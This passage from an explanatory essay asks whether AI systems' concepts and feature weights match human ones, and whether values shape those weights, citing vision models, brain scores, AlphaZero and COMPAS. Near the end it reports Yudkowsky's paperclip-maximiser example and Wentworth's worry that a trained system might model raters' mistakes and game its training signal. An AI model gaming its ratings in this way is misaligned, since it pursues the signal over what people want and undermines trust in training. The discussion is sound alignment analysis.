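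Alignment with human similarity judgements doesn't guarantee better performance either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it helps models retrieve related images but may make them worse at telling classes apart.

More capable models might acquire these weights without help, but when Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did about as well as the better of the original vision models, or slightly better, and substantially worse than the adjusted ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so this result may be out of date. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that their method ignores context and that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the first of these limitations. They also don't think a perfect match with human judgement is always desirable, since it has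 flaws that a technical system need not copy.

### Do brains and language models match?

Brain recordings might avoid some of the problems with asking people for judgements. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In most of them, researchers showed the same text, sound or pictures to people and to a model, then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's internal numbers. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's *brain score*.

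López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that brains and models may share abstract structure, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest. But the evidence that they grow more alike as models improve is mixed. Several studies found higher brain scores for larger models. When another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another, models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, scored nearly as well as models trained on billions.

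Brain scores are also weak evidence about weights, because fitting the formula sets how much each of the model's features counts. A similar kind of fitting turned SigLIP from a poor match with people into a good one. A high brain score therefore shows that the model contains information related to brain activity, but the model might weight that information quite differently from the brain.

The brain comparisons by Du and colleagues illustrate the difference. They tested how well the models' dimensions predicted the brain activity of people looking at pictures, using the dimensions from human choices as a benchmark. When they compared similarities directly, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they fitted a formula to each small region of the brain, ChatGPT's rose to 90% and Gemini's nearly matched the human ones.

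### Concepts and features that people lack

A network might also differ from people because it has found something useful that they have missed. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched its representations for directions that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept the directions that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were poorly represented in human games.

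They then gave four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters chose their moves, studied AlphaZero's, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Four players is a small sample, and without a comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what AlphaZero discovered.

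This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than it might seem. Wentworth compares such cases to snow. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they quickly form one if they move somewhere snowy. Wentworth expects that people could learn to use most of the unfamiliar concepts in AI systems, unless the systems become so large that their concepts no longer fit in a human brain.

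The features behind adversarial examples are a harder case, because people can't see them even when they know where to look. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that an image network misclassified them, for example classifying dogs as cats. They then trained a new network only on pictures like these, with labels that looked wrong to people, such as "cat" for an altered dog. The new network still recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance, so the invisible features must also occur in real photographs of cats and help to predict what is in them.

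An alteration that makes one network misclassify a photograph often has the same effect on others. Networks therefore share some features that people don't use. These features may be as real as any other regularity in the photographs, but someone looking inside a network for human concepts would not recognise them.

### How the match varies by type of concept

| Type of concept | Match with people | What remains uncertain |
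|---|---|---|
| Everyday classes, such as "dog" or "chair" | close | whether networks would agree with people about unusual examples |
| Broad categories, such as "animal" | close in language models' answers, poor in the distances of many vision models | whether newer vision models still need human judgements to get these right |
| Typical and untypical members of a category | weak in language models | whether the difference affects how models behave |
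| Colour, texture and other sensory qualities | good when models compare the qualities themselves, but language models give them little weight when comparing objects | how much of the gap comes from written descriptions that leave them out |
| Bodily movement | poor | whether robots that learn by acting would do better |
| Concepts from superhuman play | absent from human games, but partly learnable | whether the same is true outside chess |
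| Moral concepts, such as "harm" | not tested by comparing objects or rating words for their sensory qualities | whether models weight the relevant features as people do, and which people |

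## Do weighted abstractions carry moral or practical values?

Concepts such as "harm" and "consent" may get their weights partly from what people think is right. Some philosophers suspect the same of far more ordinary concepts. They argue that if data cannot determine a learner's weights, values have to. But several things besides data can determine the weights, and not all of them are moral or practical.

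### Three sorts of weight

Suppose someone is writing a guide to the mushrooms in a wood. The author gives cap colour a large weight for prediction, because mushrooms with darker caps are more often poisonous. Two lists of features fit the known mushrooms equally well, and the author picks the shorter one, thinking that simple rules are more likely to hold for mushrooms nobody has tested. This is an *epistemic* preference, one about how to find the truth. The author also has a practical and moral aim in listing every doubtful mushroom as inedible, since poisoning a reader is worse than making them miss a meal.

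We can tell these apart by asking what would change them. New evidence about mushrooms would change the weight on colour. A better theory of learning might change the preference for short lists. A cheap antidote would change the treatment of doubtful mushrooms, even though they would be just as poisonous. So only the treatment of doubtful mushrooms clearly stops the guide from being neutral in practical values.

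Nobody would write the guide if people didn't eat mushrooms, so the guide as a whole serves a practical aim. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg points out that values help to cause every research project, so in that sense all results trivially depend on them. Sterkenburg adopts a distinction from the philosopher Z. B. Ward and asks the more informative question of whether values are among the reasons for a particular choice, and whether they motivate the choice or justify it. In Ward's example, a politician votes for better healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company, but he can still justify the vote by pointing to real deficiencies in their care. An author who only wants to sell books can likewise have good evidence about cap colour.

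The aim affects which outcome the author tries to predict. Someone who dyes wool would want to know which mushrooms stain it, and would weight different features than a cook would. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes caring about how well a model predicts particular data from caring about features of the model itself. The cook and the dyer want to predict different outcomes, but the mushrooms determine how accurate each one's predictions are. A trader who wants the guide to call poisonous mushrooms edible so that he can sell them is choosing the answer to suit his aim.

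### From no free lunch to values

*Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (Dotan, 2020) argues that non-epistemic values, meaning aims other than finding the truth, are essential to choosing between theories. Many earlier arguments for this used examples from politically charged or practical sciences, so critics could reply that the scientists were imperfect or the fields unusual. Dotan's *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* explains that a mathematical theorem about learning would avoid both replies, because it would apply to every subject and to reasoners without human failings.

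The argument has five steps:

1. An epistemic value, such as simplicity, is a guide to choosing theories that is supposed to make a true choice more likely.
2. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if we assume nothing about the problem, every way of choosing has the same expected accuracy.
3. So accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one theory over another.
4. Adding simplicity or another epistemic value doesn't help, because we would need to justify it without claiming that it leads to accurate theories.
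5. Something else has to fill the gap, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

As Wolpert's critics objected, treating all patterns as equally probable is already an assumption. The resulting probabilities also depend on how we describe the options. If the possible labels for a picture are "dog" and "not dog", "dog" gets a probability of 1/2. If they are "dog", "cat" and "bird", it gets 1/3. Insisting on one of these descriptions therefore assumes something about the problem.

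Sterkenburg agrees that step 2 is too strong but thinks the argument does not need it. Dotan needs only the weaker claim that data do not determine a theory without further assumptions, which is hard to deny.

Step 4 is less secure, because the further assumptions need not be general virtues like simplicity. Sterkenburg adapts an example from Norton about crystals. A chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form, and concludes that other samples probably have it too. The chemist relies on Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This is a claim about crystals, and the chemist uses it because it seems true, without any moral or practical aim.

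Dotan could ask what justifies Haüy's principle, then what justifies that answer, and so on until we reach Hume's problem of induction. Non-epistemic values would not help there either, because wanting emeralds to be green is no evidence that they are. Sterkenburg points out that if such values could supply that kind of justification, they would solve Hume's problem. If all patterns are equally probable, no rule does better than guessing, including one that always predicts whichever label would be better for people.

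But values can give us a reason to act on a theory even if they give us no reason to believe it. Dotan's conclusion is more plausible if "choosing" a theory means deciding to rely on it.

### Could a perfect engineer avoid values?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. Defenders of value-free science accept that scientists need assumptions to get from data to conclusions, but want to limit them to epistemic values. The standard list, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson develops two objections from the work of Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science.

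One objection is that the list itself needs justifying. Kuhn's kind of consistency includes agreement with accepted theories, but feminist philosophers have defended novelty instead, because accepted theories have often helped to hide the oppression of women. Johnson argues that preferring either can reflect a political view, whether or not people notice. Johnson is probably right about some choices, but there can also be evidence about how far to trust accepted theories. For example, a new theory of metals that contradicts well-tested chemistry is probably wrong, whoever would benefit from it.

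The other objection, which Johnson finds more compelling, is that an apparently epistemic value can take on the politics of its surroundings. In 1992, US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been receiving nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treated men as the standard case.

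The dosing rule gave sex a weight of zero, which was also a mistake about prediction, since sex helps predict how much of the drug remains in the morning. The example shows that social assumptions can distort weights and that evidence can expose the distortion. The correct weight for predicting drug levels doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Values played a larger part in deciding what to study, because somebody had to think that a woman's ability to drive the next morning was worth measuring.

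Sterkenburg thinks Johnson moves too quickly from missing evidence to values, but agrees that engineers cannot avoid non-epistemic choices. An early neural network for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989, illustrates both points. They designed it assuming that a detector for a feature, such as a short stroke, is probably useful in every part of an image. They also wanted it to tolerate small shifts and distortions, so the exact position of a stroke would matter little. Both decisions set weights before training began, and both came from knowledge about shapes.

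LeCun and colleagues made other decisions partly for convenience. They trained the network to reduce squared error rather than the more obvious measure, the share of digits it misread, because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly. They also had to pick random starting values for the parameters, and nothing about handwriting made their choice the only good one.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values. Brown, in *For Values in Science* (2024), regards pragmatic considerations as no less problematic than other non-epistemic values, and reports a near consensus among specialists that value-free science is untenable. Convenience is a practical aim, so a weight that depends on it is not strictly neutral in practical values. Still, using squared error to make training easier is very different from using it to benefit one group of people,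 which calls for a moral argument. A better training method could remove the first reason.

The learning method is also only part of the system. LeCun's digits came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the network failed on some writing styles missing from its training set. Someone had to decide that this mail was representative enough. Sterkenburg accepts that such decisions interact with the design of the learner, so social aims may affect the design even if there are epistemic reasons for its main features.

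### When one mistake is worse than another

A more direct argument for practical values starts from the possibility of error. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can never be certain of a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. Johnson applies it to a program that detects people in images. An accuracy of 75% might be acceptable for switching on office lights, but detection in a self-driving car needs to be nearly perfect.

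Unequal costs can move the boundary of a category. Let p be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, C the cost of eating a poisonous one, and c the cost of throwing away an edible one. Eating the mushroom has an expected cost of pC, and throwing it away has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Throwing it away is better when

p > c / (c + C).

The threshold is 1/2 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 1/100 if poisoning is 99 times worse than wasting food. The table uses invented probabilities for five shades of cap.

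| Cap, from lightest to darkest | Probability of being poisonous | Category if both mistakes cost the same | Category if poisoning costs 99 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | food | food |
| 2 | 0.5% | food | food |
| 3 | 5% | food | not food |
| 4 | 40% | food | not food |
| 5 | 80% | not food | not food |

The mushrooms and the evidence are the same in both cases. But with equal costs, the difference between shades 4 and 5 determines the category and the difference between shades 2 and 3 has no weight. Unequal costs reverse these roles.

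One reply is that a scientist or a program should report the probabilities and let other people choose the threshold. Rudner anticipated this and answered that saying the probability is 5% means accepting another hypothesis, which could also be wrong. Defenders of value-free science respond that having a degree of confidence does not mean accepting a hypothesis. Johnson notes that this response may suit machines better than human scientists, who are far from ideal calculators of probability, but doubts that it would allow much practical use of a program.

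The reply works well if the full table is available, but less well for an abstraction, which has to discard something. Anyone who knows the five probabilities can choose their own threshold, but someone who has only the words "food" and "not food" cannot recover the probabilities. If a learner has room for just one distinction, which one it should keep depends on how serious the different mistakes would be. A system with more memory can postpone some of these decisions and so keep more of its concepts independent of any one use.

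COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of a program that reports only scores. US judges use these scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Judges are formally free to interpret the scores, but Johnson cites evidence that scores from such programs influence their rulings.

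Researchers then showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness generally conflict. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 40 people and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who won't reoffend, or 20%. In the second, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who won't, or 5%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

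More data about these two groups would not determine which kind of equality matters most. Sterkenburg suggests treating such a choice as part of stating the learner's goal, separate from the assumptions it uses to predict. This keeps the moral decision visible, although the goal still affects the learned boundary.

More than 20 years after the ugly duckling theorem, Watanabe argued in *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) that cognitive concepts must merge with evaluation, meaning decisions guided by values that depend on the occasion. On this account, people represent the world in symbols that form before language and carry both information and an estimate of value. Yet Watanabe also held that science has developed in a practically unique way, without arbitrary choices, and attributed this to a circularity in its one-way progress.

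The ugly duckling theorem does not imply this merger, but the two parts of Watanabe's later view are compatible. Values might influence which groupings people start with, and experience might then lead people to revise them in similar ways, as when biologists stopped grouping marsupial mice with ordinary mice.

### Concepts that follow human concerns

Human concerns may determine the boundaries of some concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer known for warnings about advanced AI, argues this in *Unnatural Categories* (2008), starting with the example of poisons. Hemlock and cyanide have little in common as substances, but an experiment could establish that both can kill people. "Fatal poison" therefore seems to be a factual category, provided that we know what counts as death.

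Yudkowsky then compares two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and the victim can live with the remaining one. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. We call only the brain poison fatal. Yudkowsky argues that prediction does not require this distinction, since both poisons destroy an organ, and that we draw it because we care much more about brains.

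This seems overstated, because even a learner with no concern for the victim would have reason to separate the two poisons. Losing a brain changes nearly everything the victim will do afterwards. The argument is stronger for partial damage. Doctors can find out what a severely brain-damaged patient can still do, but whether turning off life support would be murder depends on which of those abilities matter morally. No experiment can answer that until people agree on what they are testing for. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on what someone values.

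"Consent" works similarly. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation after the surgeon fails to mention a 1% risk of paralysis. A learner could predict that the patient will sign the form, be angry later and perhaps sue. Whether the patient consented depends on how much weight the missing information deserves, and people usually decide how much by asking what would make it acceptable to operate.

This causes trouble for training by example. Yudkowsky imagines people who want an AI system to make paperclips for their own sake. They show it paperclips and near misses, such as staples, until it sorts new examples as they would. It then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules, which its trainers would have rejected if they had thought of them. As with emeralds examined before 2030, the training examples fit both the trainers' concept and the system's. Human judgements like those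 Muttenthaler and colleagues used to adjust vision models can supply missing weights, but people can only judge the cases that somebody thinks to show them.

A purely predictive learner might still acquire such concepts, because people are part of what it has to predict. To predict a court's verdict or a patient's complaint, it needs a rough model of what the court or the patient counts as consent. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues more generally that any model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values somewhere.

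If so, a learner could represent "what people here count as consent" without sharing the concerns behind it, much as a visitor can learn which foods a religion forbids. Two observers with quite different values could then agree on what the community counts as consent. Their description would be neutral between them, even though the community's weights depended on moral aims.

Communities disagree about consent, so a learner might need several concepts of it, none of which would be "the" human concept. In a case nobody has considered, people's answers may depend on how the question is worded. A learner could also predict where people draw a line without knowing where they should draw it. In 1800, it could have predicted whom American courts would treat as property, but that would not have made the courts right.

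### Having a concept and being guided by it

A poisoner needs an accurate concept of a fatal dose. An AI system could likewise have an accurate concept of harm and still cause harm, because having a concept does not determine how the system uses it.

*Alignment By Default* distinguishes between containing information about human values and representing those values in a form people can find. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain all the information about that person's values, but nobody would know where to look for them. A neural network might instead represent human values in a simple form, such as a single direction in its representation space. In 2020, Wentworth gave this about a 70% chance for a broad class of systems trained to predict. Wentworth reasoned that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that information about humans includes their values just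 as information about trees includes their branching patterns.

Wentworth was much less confident that further training would make a system pursue those values. Human ratings and other training signals are imperfect substitutes for what people want. A system could score well by using its model of human values, or by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. For the system to use the values, the ratings would have to be accurate enough to indicate them but too noisy for the system to work out how the ratings were produced. Wentworth warned that ratings may not be able to meet both conditions, and gave this step a 10–20% chance if the network did represent human values simply. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, which fits Wentworth's overall short-term figure of about 10%.

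In a later comment, Wentworth described the 70% differently, as the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures. For example, two people may share the concepts of liberty and safety but weight them differently, and so disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

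This distinction works well for trees, which people can identify without deciding how much trees matter. It is less clear for harm and consent, because people have to weigh some values against others to decide what counts as either. So the higher estimate may be too optimistic for the concepts that people would most want to use in an AI system's goals.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied with a more qualified view, expecting an AI system's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they only help to predict the natural world, as with electrons, but less well for concepts about possible actions. The biggest differences would be in concepts that depend on how the mind using them works. "Easy to understand", for instance, depends on how much effort something takes a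 human, and Yudkowsky thinks human values depend on human minds in a similar way.

About a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI system would not use the concept "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still need the concept to predict people. Wentworth gave no new percentage for human values, but argued that people could use such concepts to align AI systems, as long as they did not expect the systems to care about the concepts automatically.
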